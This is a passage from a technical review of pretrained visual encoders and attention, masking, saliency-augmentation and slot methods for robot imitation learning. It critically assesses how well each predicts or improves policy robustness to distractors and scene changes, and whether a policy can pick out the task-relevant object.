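### What ten encoders can establish

Each encoder's result averages thousands of runs, so random variation between runs has little effect. But the correlation has only ten data points, which are not independent. Three of the ViTs use masked autoencoding, two use MoCo-v3, and DINOv2 is a scaled-up DINO. Differences between a few families of training methods could therefore produce much of the correlation.

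The comparison between predictors is also uneven. ImageNet accuracy and shape bias both require a classifier on top of the encoder, and five of the 15 encoders had no ready-made one. Burns and colleagues left those five out of the two correlations but kept all ten ViTs for the segmentation score. The three missing ViTs are the ones trained by masked autoencoding, including the version of MVP that collapsed. Its low segmentation score and collapse strengthen the segmentation correlation, but its exclusion meant it could not strengthen the other two. Because of the missing classifiers, the promising correlation they report between shape bias and robustness among ResNets also rests on only three networks.

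The image alterations used in pretraining are another possible explanation for the robustness. DINO and MoCo-v3 train a network to give the same summary of a photograph when its colours change, which directly prepares it for changes in lighting. MVP does not train for this. The alterations could produce both the outlines and the robustness, in which case the outlines would predict success without causing it. Burns and colleagues conclude that the choice of alterations matters more than whether the training uses labels.

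However, alterations cannot explain all the differences in robustness. The DINO ResNet had the same training recipe and photographs as the DINO ViT, and roughly as many parameters, yet the ViT did much better in changed scenes. DINOv2 also learned from heavily altered images, about a hundred times as many as DINO, but did worse than DINO in both familiar and changed scenes. The combination of architecture and training therefore matters, and how well an encoder outlines objects remains a reasonable candidate for the reason. A stronger test would change an encoder's segmentation while keeping its architecture, data and alterations fixed.

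The real-robot test is inconclusive. Burns and colleagues trained ACT on 50 demonstrations of picking up a screwdriver with ALOHA, a two-armed robot with four cameras. They used ViT encoders of the same size, initialized with either MVP's or MoCo-v3's weights. With the screwdriver in a new place and the light coming from a new direction, the MoCo-v3 policy succeeded in four of ten trials and the MVP policy in none of ten. If the encoders were equally good, four successes in 20 trials would all come from the same encoder about 9% of the time. Burns and colleagues report success rates only for the changed scene, so it is unclear whether MVP made the policy fragile or never worked well on this task.

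How the policies failed is more informative. The MVP policy did not locate the screwdriver, whereas the MoCo-v3 policy located it reliably but often chose a poor grasp point. This fits the idea that segmentation helps a policy find objects. But the test added no distractors, and the two encoders differ in training data as well as segmentation, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

### From any object to the task's objects

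A high segmentation score would not show which object the coffee-cup policy follows. Suppose the cup and the bowl each cover 20 patches, and the true mask includes both. An attention region that covers only the cup or only the bowl scores 20/40 = 0.5, while one that covers both scores 1. The encoder with the perfect score supplies clean features for both objects, and with such features every blend of the two rules still fitted the demonstrations.

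*Robots Pre-Train Robots* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure called manipulation centricity that distinguishes between the cup and the bowl. It uses Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that most influence a network's output. The score is the Jaccard index between a mask of the highlighted regions and a true mask of the robot's gripper and the task-relevant objects, averaged over frames from the demonstrations. To make the true masks, people mark a few key points on the gripper and those objects, and the segmentation model SAM 2 extends the marks through the video. An encoder for which Grad-CAM highlighted the bowl instead of the cup would score close to zero on this measure.

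Across 20 simulated tasks, from tabletop grasping to opening things with a robotic hand, manipulation centricity had a Pearson correlation of 0.93 with the success of behavior-cloned policies. The correlation was positive in all four simulators, though its strength varied. In one task where MVP did poorly, the regions it highlighted were on the table instead of the gripper or the objects.

Jiang and colleagues also compared only a few encoders: four existing ones, a version of R3M that they retrained on robot data, and their own. If the correlation of 0.93 includes all six, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.99. They measured success in each simulator's ordinary test scenes and kept the best result from several points in training. Their finding therefore concerns how well an encoder supports a task in general, and doesn't show that manipulation centricity predicts success when someone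 adds a kettle or moves the bowl.

Retraining R3M gives somewhat better evidence than comparing unrelated encoders, because the training method stays the same. Jiang and colleagues replaced its human video with DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, and both manipulation centricity and success rose. They then trained their own encoder on 36,000 DROID recordings to match images to the robot's movements, predict its actions, and produce similar representations for frames from nearby moments. It beat the strongest earlier encoder by 14.8% in simulation. But training on images of robot arms could improve a policy in many ways besides making the encoder focus on the right regions.

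Manipulation centricity refines the segmentation score by measuring overlap with task-relevant objects, which a person must identify. It is a property of the frozen encoder, and a policy trained on top of it can still give a relevant object too little weight. Other researchers therefore measure how much of a policy's own attention falls on task objects.

### Reading the state of the scene

An outline shows where an object is in the image, but grasping the object also requires its distance and orientation. Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, therefore test how much of a scene's physical state can be recovered from an encoder's features. A simulator already stores this state, so the correct answers need no manual labeling. For each object, they average the features inside a given bounding box and train a single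 linear layer to predict position, orientation, size and material. Another layer predicts the lighting and the robot's joint angles and gripper position from features of the whole image. They rescale each result across the encoders being compared, then average the results into one score per encoder.

They applied this to nine encoders in three simulators: Meta-World, the household simulator RoboCasa, and SimplerEnv, which imitates real setups with a Google robot and a WidowX arm. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each measure and the success of policies trained on the frozen encoders.

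| Measure | Meta-World | RoboCasa | SimplerEnv, Google robot | SimplerEnv, WidowX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State prediction | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Segmentation | −0.27 | 0.53 | −0.48 | 0.05 |
| Shape bias | −0.91 | −0.29 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.59 | 0.24 | −0.66 | −0.25 |

Segmentation looks like a poor predictor here, but Burns and colleagues measured it differently. Dong and colleagues trained a small segmentation network on each encoder's features and scored its output against simulator masks. An encoder's features may contain enough information for such a network to find an object even if the encoder's [CLS] attention is elsewhere. Dong and colleagues also included ResNets and an image generator among their nine encoders, whereas the original claim covered only ViTs.

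RoboCasa is the one simulator where segmentation was a fairly good predictor, and also the one that Dong and colleagues single out for a large difference between training and test scenes. This is consistent with segmentation mattering more for robustness than for ordinary success, though they attribute the result to RoboCasa's need for accurate object localisation. Under either explanation, the result is weak evidence about choosing the right object, because none of the nine encoders exceeded 8% success on any of RoboCasa's eight pick-and-place tasks. Most of the differences between encoders must have come from other tasks, such as opening doors.

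Dong and colleagues also tried restricting the state to the target objects and the gripper, which removes everything irrelevant to the task. The correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.62 in Meta-World and rose from 0.76 to 0.77 in RoboCasa. An encoder that represents the cup's position well probably represents the bowl's well too, so identifying the relevant object adds little to a comparison of frozen encoders. Identifying it could still matter a great deal to the policy, which has to act on one position and ignore the other. The bounding boxes also hide part of this problem, because they give the readout each object's location in advance.

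An intervention gives state prediction some support. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned five encoders in Meta-World with state prediction added to the training loss, success rose for all five, by between 2.8 points for DINOv2 and 7.2 points for MoCo-v3. Scores from the simulated WidowX scene also correlated strongly with success on a real arm across five encoders and two tasks. State prediction is therefore better supported than segmentation as a way to choose an encoder that will perform well. It does not replace Burns and colleagues' score as a predictor of robustness, because these experiments do not isolate the effect of changing a scene.

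In *Thoughts and Lessons on Using Visual Foundation Models for Manipulation*, Chen, Pang and Stadie (2025) tested 11 encoders on 21 manipulation tasks. They found that success correlated strongly with how well the encoders' features could be used to reconstruct edges and predict keypoints. Edges and keypoints carry precise geometry, such as the position of a handle, that a segmentation mask partly loses.

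### Policies that read every patch

The [CLS] attention map matters most if the policy takes the [CLS] token as its input, but many newer policies read all the patch vectors instead. *HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang et al., 2026) compared 20 encoders using a policy that reads the patch vectors and discards the [CLS] token. It tested them on 12 kitchen tasks for a simulated humanoid in RoboCasa and 12 tasks for a pair of simulated arms in RoboTwin, where clutter, lighting and textures vary at random.

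When Liang and colleagues replaced the patches from each camera with their average, success on the kitchen tasks fell from 32.3% to 9.9% with DINOv2 and from 31.2% to 6.4% with DINOv3. A policy that reads the patches can learn its own attention over them, so it does not have to rely on where the encoder's [CLS] token attends. This weakens the original reason for expecting the segmentation score to matter and helps explain why later object-based methods build slots from DINOv2's patch features.

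Published segmentation results did not predict success in this benchmark. Across nine encoders, the rank correlation between success and segmentation scores on PASCAL VOC, the photo dataset that Burns and colleagues used, was 0.10 for the kitchen tasks and −0.43 for RoboTwin, neither of them significant. With only nine encoders, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so this comparison can detect only a strong relationship. The segmentation scores also come from trained readouts, as in Dong and colleagues' comparison, rather than from attention maps.

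Better segmentation evidently doesn't guarantee better control, even between closely related encoders. At matched sizes, DINOv3 scores 1.65 to 6.37 points higher than DINOv2 on ADE20k, another segmentation benchmark, but policies using DINOv3 did 1.06 to 8.56 points worse on the kitchen tasks and about 19 to 22 points worse in RoboTwin. DINOv2 also did better in three tasks on physical robots.

The most promising alternative in HIVE-Bench is an inverse-dynamics test, in which a small network receives the features of two frames 16 steps apart and predicts the movement commanded between them. In RoboTwin, vision encoders with lower error on this test tended to have higher success (rank correlation −0.75, 95% interval −0.90 to −0.40). The correlation was weaker on the kitchen tasks, at −0.47 for a policy shared between tasks and −0.38 for separate policies.

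This test can narrow the choice of encoders in one setting but do worse than random selection in another. In RoboTwin, the five encoders with the lowest error included one with 53.2% success, close to the 53.7% of the best of all 20. For the separate kitchen policies, the best of the five selected encoders reached 32.6%, while the best of five chosen at random would average 36.3%. Liang and colleagues conclude that no measurement is stable enough to replace trials with the actual policy.

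HIVE-Bench is a better guide to ordinary success than general segmentation benchmarks, but it does not test Burns and colleagues' narrower claim. Liang and colleagues did not compute the attention-map score, and they report a policy's success within each suite, not how much that success drops when the scene changes. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues repeated Burns and colleagues' experiment.

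A score measured on a frozen encoder may not hold after fine-tuning. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned five encoders with the policy in RoboTwin, success rose for all five and predictions of the robot's movement improved, but in four of them the object's position became harder to recover from the features. Training on demonstrations evidently favours information that predicts the recorded actions, even if the features then represent the objects less accurately. In the coffee-cup task, the bowl's position predicts those actions just as well as the cup's does, so fine-tuning could strengthen the bowl's influence even in an encoder that originally separated the two perfectly.

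## Learning where to look from the demonstrations alone

A policy that reads all of an encoder's patch vectors still has to find the few that matter. OREO treats all objects alike, but other methods try to favour the ones the task needs, using only the recorded demonstrations. If this worked, it would be the easiest remedy for causal confusion to apply, since it needs neither new recordings nor a person to mark the relevant objects.

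### A query trained by the cloning loss

Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, insert a single attention layer between a frozen encoder and the policy. If F is a matrix with one patch vector per row, the layer (AFA for short) computes

$$\text{AFA}(q,F) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q\,(FW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) F W_V$$

This is the calculation behind the [CLS] token's summary, with the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ producing the keys (of length $d_k$) and the values. Here the query q is instead a learned vector that is the same for every image. Training adjusts q, $W_K$, $W_V$ and the policy to minimize the squared error between predicted and demonstrated actions, while the encoder stays fixed.

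Pretraining shaped the [CLS] token's attention, which Burns and colleagues scored, to summarise photographs in general. AFA's query learns from one robot's task.

Robot policies often use two other ways of condensing the patches. Spatial Softmax treats each feature channel as a heat map and returns the average position of its activity. If a channel responds equally to a cup at 10 centimetres and a kettle at 50, the result is 30 centimetres, where there may be nothing. TokenLearner uses a small network to give every position a weight between 0 and 1, multiplies the features by these weights and averages them over the image.

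Tsagkas and colleagues argue that TokenLearner loses location information when it averages, and that its weights become unstable in new scenes because they depend on the current image. Both points partly apply to AFA. It also sums over positions, so it keeps location only if the patch vectors encode it, and its keys also come from the current image. AFA's softmax may matter more, because it makes the patch weights sum to one, whereas TokenLearner can give high weights to both the cup and the tablecloth. Tsagkas and colleagues also point out that TokenLearner was designed to train jointly with its encoder, which is impossible when the encoder is frozen.

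### Fourteen encoders and two robot arms

In simulation, Tsagkas and colleagues used seven ViTs and seven ResNets on ten Meta-World tasks, with 25 demonstrations per task and five training runs per policy. They fed the policy either the encoder's global summary (the [CLS] token for ViTs, the average of each channel for ResNets) or the output of Spatial Softmax, TokenLearner or AFA. The changed scenes had different lighting or one of 30 tabletop textures, but no new objects.

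AFA had the highest success in changed scenes with 11 of the 14 encoders, often tripling the success of the global summary. In familiar scenes it raised average success only from 63.1% to 66.4%. Encoders trained by masked autoencoding or similar methods gained most, probably because reconstructing hidden patches trains them to encode local detail. With CLIP and the ViT trained on labelled photographs, no alternative beat the global summary, which Tsagkas and colleagues attribute to training that emphasises the image as a whole. With R3M, TokenLearner did slightly better than AFA. Spatial Softmax slightly improved success in familiar scenes but did worse than the global summary in changed scenes with 11 of the encoders.

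*When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos et al., 2025), an earlier version of the study, also tested a deeper policy network, with as many extra parameters as AFA adds. It performed worse than AFA, so extra capacity alone does not explain the gain. Opening a drawer was the only task that benefited little from AFA, perhaps because a drawer is large and the gripper stays open throughout.

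Tests on two physical arms did include distractors.

| Task and scene | Global summary | AFA |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, familiar | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Pick and place, distractors added | 17.5% | 75.0% |
| Pushing, familiar | 80% | 80% |
| Pushing, distractors or new lighting | 0% | 100% |

In the pick-and-place task, a small SO-101 arm had to put a blue cardboard box into a tin can. The 60 demonstrations had no distractors, while the changed scenes had up to seven, drawn from 20 household items. Each figure comes from 20 runs, with half a point for picking up the box and half for placing it. Without AFA, the policy could not complete the task with even one distractor present, so it probably scored its 17.5% by picking up the box seven times and never placing it.

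The pushing experiment, on a KUKA arm, had only 10 runs in familiar scenes and 16 in changed ones. If the runs were split equally between the two policies, AFA succeeded in all eight of its runs in changed scenes, and the global-summary policy succeeded in none. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference, but eight runs are too few to show that AFA is always reliable.

The demonstrations contained no distractors, so training never showed the policy an object to ignore. The attention weight on a distractor such as a kettle depends on how well its keys match the query. Suppose the cup and the kettle each cover 20 patches and everything else gets negligible weight. If the kettle's patches score 3 lower than the cup's before the softmax, the kettle receives $e^{-3}/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 5% of the weight. If they score the same, it receives half. A second cup might well score the same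 as the first, and lookalikes made ACT fail in the experiments of Chavan and colleagues. The 20 household items are a weaker test of whether the policy can ignore lookalikes.

### Focused attention as a predictor

Tsagkas and colleagues looked for properties of the ViTs' attention maps, measured on the demonstrations, that correlate with success in changed scenes. One is attention mass, the share of the weight that falls on the robot arm and the objects it handles, which they outlined with SAM 2. Its correlation with success was 0.81. The other is entropy,

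$$H = -\sum_i \alpha_i \log \alpha_i$$

which is low when the weights $\alpha_i$ concentrate on a few patches. Its correlation with success was −0.87. AFA increased attention mass and reduced entropy.

The correlations cover seven ViTs, each with and without AFA. AFA improved both attention and success, so the difference between the two groups could account for much of a correlation computed across all 14 points. That correlation would then be less useful for choosing an encoder.

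Entropy also doesn't show which object the policy follows. Attention spread evenly over 196 patches has an entropy of 5.3, and attention spread evenly over a 20-patch object has an entropy of 3.0, whether that object is the cup or the bowl. Attention mass could distinguish the cup from the bowl, but only after someone decides which objects to outline. Attention mass also counts the arm, so a map focused entirely on the arm would get a perfect score without locating the cup.

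Ignoring distractors is not enough for good control either, because a policy can do so and still lack the precise location it needs. Chavan and colleagues trained one version of ACT on demonstrations with synthetic lookalikes pasted into the images, and another that also received attention supervision and pictures of the target. When distractors appeared, the features feeding the action output changed less in the first version (a cosine distance of 0.0011, against 0.0125 in the second). Yet after a correct pick and lift, the first version placed the object successfully in only 66.3% of runs, compared with 100% for the second. The first version's features also distinguished less clearly between containers on the left and right.

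### A constant mask over the state

AFA computes new weights for every image, whereas TransMASK, by Parekh and colleagues, learns one mask for the whole task. It works on a state vector s made up of features from two camera images, the robot's own state, and bounding boxes for the objects in view. The policy receives z = Ms, where M is a square matrix of learned weights, and trains with the ordinary cloning loss:

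$$L(\psi,M) = \sum_{(s,a)} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_\psi(Ms) - a \rVert^2$$

A softmax makes the weights in each row of M add up to one, so giving more weight to one feature leaves less for the others. Parekh and colleagues expect training to assign this limited weight to the features that most reliably explain the expert's actions.

A feature disappears from z only if its weight is close to zero in every row. Suppose two rows have weights (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Three times the first output minus twice the second equals the first feature exactly, and the policy could recover the second feature in the same way. The competition within rows therefore makes selection more likely but does not guarantee it.

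A constant mask also treats each number in the state as either relevant or irrelevant throughout the task. This suits bounding boxes fairly well, but ordinary image features often mix several objects. In the simulated tests, a different table, new lighting and altered blocks reduced every method's success by at least 45%. Parekh and colleagues attribute TransMASK's drop partly to image features that kept small weights.

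The TransMASK experiments covered picking, pushing and rotating in simulation, with 100 to 150 demonstrations per task, and picking, stacking and scooping on a UR10 arm, with 20 to 25 per task. For the arm, the scene was changed by covering the table with a white sheet. TransMASK clearly beat plain behavior cloning in the changed scenes. It was only slightly ahead of CLASS, a contrastive method, on the real arm, and slightly but not significantly behind it in one simulated pushing test. However, half of CLASS's demonstrations came from the changed scene, while none of TransMASK's did. The paper's abstract reports an advantage of at least 30% over the baselines in changed scenes, while its introduction reports about 9% over the next best method.

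The learned mask looked sensible in simulation, keeping the weight on the robot's state and the boxes around the object and target while the weights of the table and background fell towards zero. But the training scenes contained distractors in random positions, four in the picking and pushing tasks and two or three on the real table. The demonstrations therefore contained evidence that the distractors' positions did not predict the actions. TransMASK used this evidence well, but these results don't show how it would perform without it.

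Even random placement can leave misleading patterns in a small dataset. Across 20 demonstrations, the correlation between two unrelated starting positions has a standard deviation of about 0.23. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that such accidental correlations can lead the mask to keep irrelevant features.

### Blending photographs into the regions a policy ignores

A policy's own sensitivity to its input can also guide training. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, present RoboSaGA, which blends unrelated pictures into the training images, mostly where the policy's encoder responds least. It first computes a saliency map, which estimates how strongly each pixel affects the encoder's output. It then forms

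$$x^* = s \odot x + (1-s) \odot x_0$$

where x is the original image, $x_0$ is a random picture, and s is the saliency of each pixel, scaled to between 0 and 1 and capped at 0.8. Even the most salient pixels therefore take 20% of their value from the random picture. There are about 6,000 such pictures, mostly ordinary photographs. The method alters half of each training batch, after ten initial passes through the data without any blending. It stores old saliency maps and refreshes only some of them at each step, which cuts the processing time from 0.70 to 0.22 seconds per batch.

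Zhuang and colleagues tested three kinds of policy on four simulated tasks and one real pick-and-place task. They measured a performance gap by taking the success in familiar scenes of a policy trained only with random cropping and subtracting the tested policy's success in changed scenes, so a smaller gap is better. Random overlay blends in the same pictures at half strength across the whole image, without using saliency.

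| Changed scenes | Random cropping | Random overlay | RoboSaGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, backgrounds | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Simulation, distractors | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Simulation, average | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Real arm, distractors | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Real arm, average | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Most of the improvement came from adding random pictures, not from choosing where to put them. Random overlay accounts for 0.36 of the 0.46 reduction in the average simulated gap and 0.53 of the 0.66 reduction on the real arm. The gap also shrinks when a policy performs better in general. For the simplest policy on the real arm, RoboSaGA raised success in familiar scenes from 70% to 85%, and its gap with distractors was −0.10. Each real-arm success rate comes from only 20 trials.

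Saliency did help with distractors in a further comparison that used the simplest policy on three simulated tasks. The gap was 0.31 with random overlay and 0.06 with RoboSaGA. A variant that kept the salient regions intact and replaced everything else also had a gap of 0.06, but its gap was 0.55 when the background changed, compared with 0.13 for RoboSaGA.

The saliency maps often missed what a person would consider relevant. When one policy placed a nut on a peg, its front-camera map highlighted neither the nut nor the peg, although its wrist-camera map highlighted the peg and the hole. This may not be a mistake, because a policy can get the same information from another camera, earlier frames or its joint readings.

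More intuitive maps did not guarantee robustness either. In a two-armed hammer-passing task, the simplest policy had the most intuitive maps, but with RoboSaGA it succeeded in only 5% of runs with new backgrounds. The recurrent and diffusion policies had less intuitive maps but succeeded in 20% and 58% of runs, respectively. This fits poorly with the attention-mass result, though the three policies differ in much more than their maps.

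### When the nuisance predicts the action perfectly

The test distractors for AFA and RoboSaGA were absent from the demonstrations, and those for TransMASK appeared in random positions, so the distractors were not correlated with the expert's actions. The results are good evidence that these methods help a policy handle new clutter and backgrounds, but none of the tests moved an object whose position had predicted the actions in training.

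If AFA were trained on the coffee-cup task, a query that picks out the bowl's patches would give the policy as much information about the right movement as one that picks out the cup's. Dai and colleagues point out more generally that training features together with a policy does not guarantee that they match the relevant ones. AFA's attention could focus sharply on the bowl, with low entropy, and adding a new kettle might not change it. Such a policy could pass every distractor test above and still miss the cup once someone moved the bowl.

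TransMASK's competition does not solve this problem either. If positions are measured from their averages, a mask row that divides its weight between the cup and the bowl produces the same blend as the policy $\pi_\lambda$ in the cup-and-bowl calculation, where λ is the weight on the bowl. Random variation in the bowl's offset pushes λ towards zero, but halving that variation makes the push four times weaker. With no variation, training does not change λ, so a mask that starts with equal weights on the cup and the bowl keeps them.

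RoboSaGA could make matters worse. Suppose a linear policy puts 60% of its weight on the bowl and 40% on the cup, and saliency is proportional to weight. After scaling and capping, the bowl's saliency is 0.8 and the cup's is 0.67, so the random picture obscures the cup more. If the picture acts as independent noise in each region, the best weight for a region on the blended images is proportional to s/(1 − s)², where s is the region's saliency. The bowl's share of the weight then rises to 77%, and to 97% if the saliency is recomputed and the step repeated. Any split between the bowl and the cup fits the unblended images equally well, so training on them doesn't shift weight back to the cup.

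If the policy had started with 60% on the cup, the same arithmetic would strengthen its preference for the cup. Saliency tends to amplify whatever preference the policy forms before the blending starts. If training favours large, bright features early, as Xing and colleagues suggest, that preference may well be for the bowl. Random overlay treats both regions alike and would pull this policy towards an even split.

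The closest experiment is Chen and colleagues' cube-transfer test, though its six extra cubes gave no information about the red cube's position. Their method, Causal-ACT, applies de Haan and colleagues' search to the encoder's features. It randomly switches off about half of the features at each training step, then later selects a set of features based on the reward in trial runs. The table reports success with the six extra cubes removed.

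| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| ACT, six fixed cubes in training | 23% |
| Causal-ACT, random set of features | 48% |
| Causal-ACT, set chosen by trial runs | 82% |
| Causal-ACT, all features | 2% |
| ACT, always six cubes, varied in training | 34% |
| ACT, one to six cubes, varied in training | 91% |

Training with random sets of features more than doubled the success rate, and choosing among those sets added another 34 percentage points. That choice used rewards from trial runs, which are not part of the cloning loss. Trial runs would identify the cup as the relevant object only if they included scenes where the bowl's position did not predict the cup's, because on the original counter a policy that follows the bowl earns the same reward. The 2% result does not show that irrelevant features are harmful in themselves, since the policy had never trained with all its features switched on.

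The last two rows show plain ACT trained on different demonstrations, in which the extra cubes' colours and positions varied. When every demonstration had six extra cubes, the policy succeeded on the emptier table only 34% of the time. When the number of extra cubes also varied evenly from one to six, it succeeded 91% of the time, more often than Causal-ACT with its chosen features. Much of the original failure therefore seems to have come from never seeing a less crowded table in training, and more varied demonstrations largely fixed it without any mechanism for deciding where to look.

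## Dividing the scene into slots

AFA, TransMASK and RoboSaGA try to pick out the relevant information from features that may mix several objects. Slot methods first separate the objects by compressing the image into a few vectors, called slots, each of which ideally describes one object. The policy then acts on these slots. For the coffee-cup task, this splits the problem into two questions: does the encoder put the cup and the bowl in different slots, and if so, does the policy follow the cup's slot? Most of the published experiments address the first question.

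### How patches end up in slots

The usual mechanism is slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). An encoder turns the image into N patch vectors $x_i$. The K slots $s_j$ start as random draws from one normal distribution with a learned mean and spread. Since no slot has parameters of its own, any slot can hold any object, and K can change after training.

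Each round begins by scoring every patch against every slot and applying a softmax:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{il}}}$$

Here k and q are learned linear maps and D is the length of their outputs. The sum in the denominator runs over the slots. In AFA and the [CLS] token's attention it runs over the patches, so two queries could both concentrate on the cup. In slot attention, each patch's weights sum to one across the slots, so a slot that takes most of the weight from the cup's patches leaves little for the others. Every patch must also be assigned to a slot or split among several.

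A second normalisation, this time over the patches, turns the weights into an average for each slot:

$$W_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} A_{lj}}, \qquad u_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} W_{ij}\, v(x_i)$$

where v is another learned linear map. A small recurrent network then combines $u_j$ with the slot's previous value, and the next round starts from the result. Locatello and colleagues use three rounds.

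Suppose an image has 20 cup patches, 20 bowl patches and 156 counter patches, and the model has three slots, A, B and C. By chance, the slots' starting vectors give each cup patch scores of 3, 1 and 0 with A, B and C, each bowl patch 1, 3 and 0, and each counter patch 0, 0 and 2. The softmax assigns A 84% of each cup patch and 11% of each counter patch. Because there are so many counter patches, A's average is still 47% cup, 46% counter and 6% bowl.

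The later rounds can be worked out by hand if each slot becomes its average and its score with a kind of patch is eight times that kind's share of the slot. The cup's share of A then rises to 86% in the second round and 99% in the third. Locatello and colleagues saw a similar progression in their attention maps, where one slot still covered parts of several objects after the first round, but slots had begun to specialise by the second.

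The competition produces groups, but they need not be objects. That depends on the training signal, which usually comes from a decoder that reconstructs the image from the slots. Reconstructing pixels works for simple coloured shapes but fails on realistic scenes. Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, suggest that the network can reduce a pixel loss quickly by matching colours, without finding objects. Their method, DINOSAUR, reconstructs the features $h_i$ of a frozen DINO encoder instead. In its simpler version, the decoder turns each slot j into a prediction $\hat{y}_{ij}$ for every patch, along with a value $\alpha_{ij}$ for how strongly the slot claims that patch:

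$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{K} m_{ij}\,\hat{y}_{ij}, \qquad m_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{\alpha_{il}}}, \qquad L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert y_i - h_i\rVert^2$$

DINO's features vary little within an object, so a slot that holds a single object can reconstruct them well from one short vector. This requires no labels or robot data. Unlike OREO's codes, slots can also represent two identical mugs separately.

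### Frozen slots in changed scenes

In *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) ran the main test of slots in robot policies. Their slot encoder is a version of DINOSAUR built on DINOv2, with an extra layer that passes the slots from one moment to the next. It gives the policy ten slots, compared with 196 patch vectors from DINOv2 alone. They trained the slot layers of one version on COCO photographs and the slot layers of another on robot video, including DROID. They then kept all encoders frozen and used the same kind of transformer policy whether the input was slots, patches or a single summary vector.

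They tested the policies on Meta-World, on 90 tasks in LIBERO's simulated kitchens, offices and living rooms, and on four tasks with a real Franka arm, such as putting cans into a bin. In familiar scenes, slots roughly matched the best alternatives. On the Franka, the robot-video version succeeded in 56% of runs, about as often as an ordinary ResNet, and the photograph version in 48%. The table shows success in changed scenes for Meta-World and the Franka, since the LIBERO tests included no changed scenes. Theia is a ViT trained to reproduce the features of several other vision models, including CLIP.

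| Encoder | Meta-World, distractors | Meta-World, textures | Meta-World, lighting | Franka, distractors | Franka, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patches | 39% | 27% | 52% | 6% | 8% |
| Theia patches | 65% | 28% | 48% | 6% | 8% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 0% | 22% | 15% | 10% |
| Slots, photographs | 21% | 48% | 71% | 27% | 29% |
| Slots, robot video | 46% | 36% | 65% | 37% | 44% |

The most informative comparison is between DINOv2 and the photograph version, which adds slot layers to DINOv2. In simulation, the slots raised success by 21 points with new textures and 19 with new lighting, but lowered it by 18 with distractors. The way slots form may explain the difference. A new tabletop mainly changes the slots that hold the table and leaves the cup's slot much as it was, whereas the patches of a distractor such as a new kettle have to go into one of the ten slots.

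Chapin and colleagues suggest that Theia did best with simulated distractors because CLIP's training on captions helps the policy ignore irrelevant patches. They did not test this explanation, and Theia's advantage in simulation did not carry over to the Franka.

Slots also led with distractors on the real arm. Each Franka figure comes from 48 runs, so the slots' 27% is about 13 successes and DINOv2's 6% is about three. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the photograph version's lead over ResNet-50, which had about seven successes, is less certain. The DINOv2 policy was already clearly worse in familiar scenes, which accounts for part of the slots' lead over it.

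*Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025), by the same four researchers, appears to be an earlier version of this study. Most of its Meta-World figures are identical, so it is not independent evidence, but it shows how much the conclusion about distractors depends on the baseline. Its baseline was DINOv2's single summary vector, which scored 11% with simulated distractors, so the slots' 21% looked like an improvement, but that is still lower than the score for DINOv2's patches. In general, the summary vector worked better than the patches in the earlier version and worse in the later one.

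The earlier version used a cheaper arm, the SO-100, and five other tasks. In those tests, Theia had the highest success rate with distractors, 32%, while four slot encoders scored between 18% and 28%. Slots therefore did better with real distractors only in the Franka experiment, but did better with new textures on both arms.

Chapin and colleagues also described each object with DINOv2 features taken from inside a mask from the segmentation model SAM. That policy failed to learn the tasks even in familiar scenes. But they deliberately withheld the masks' coordinates, so the policy received each object's appearance without an explicit position to reach for. They also report that the masks were unstable over time. The result is weak evidence that slots are better than segmentation masks.

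### When two objects share a slot

To find out why distractors caused so much trouble, Chapin and colleagues examined which patches each slot covered. The slots for the background and the robot arm barely changed, but features of the distractors leaked into the slots that held the target object or the gripper, a problem they call slot merging. In one image from the earlier version, a slot that should have held only a hammer also covers a brown box.

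A slot that merges two objects can mislead a policy even if the policy picks the right slot. If one slot covers a kettle and a cup of the same size, and the features encode position linearly, the slot's average gives a position midway between them. Spatial Softmax can make the same error.

If the cup and bowl merge into one slot in the demonstrations, the slot can cause the same error as causal confusion. When both objects cover the same number of patches, the slot records a position halfway between them. The bowl's offset from the cup never changes in training, so the policy can correct for it and reproduce every demonstration exactly. Moving the bowl 20 centimetres after training shifts the slot's position by 10 centimetres, and the gripper misses the cup by the same distance. This is the even blend, λ = ½, from the cup-and-bowl calculation, but here the encoder has fixed the blend, and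 the policy cannot undo it unless another slot records where the cup is.

More slots should make merging less common. Chapin and colleagues tested this in Meta-World using the frozen robot-video encoder, which they had trained with ten slots. They extracted between 4 and 20 slots from it and trained a new policy for each number. When distractors were present, success was 34% with four slots, 46% with ten and 60% with twenty. In familiar scenes, however, success fell from 76% with ten slots to about 61% with twenty.

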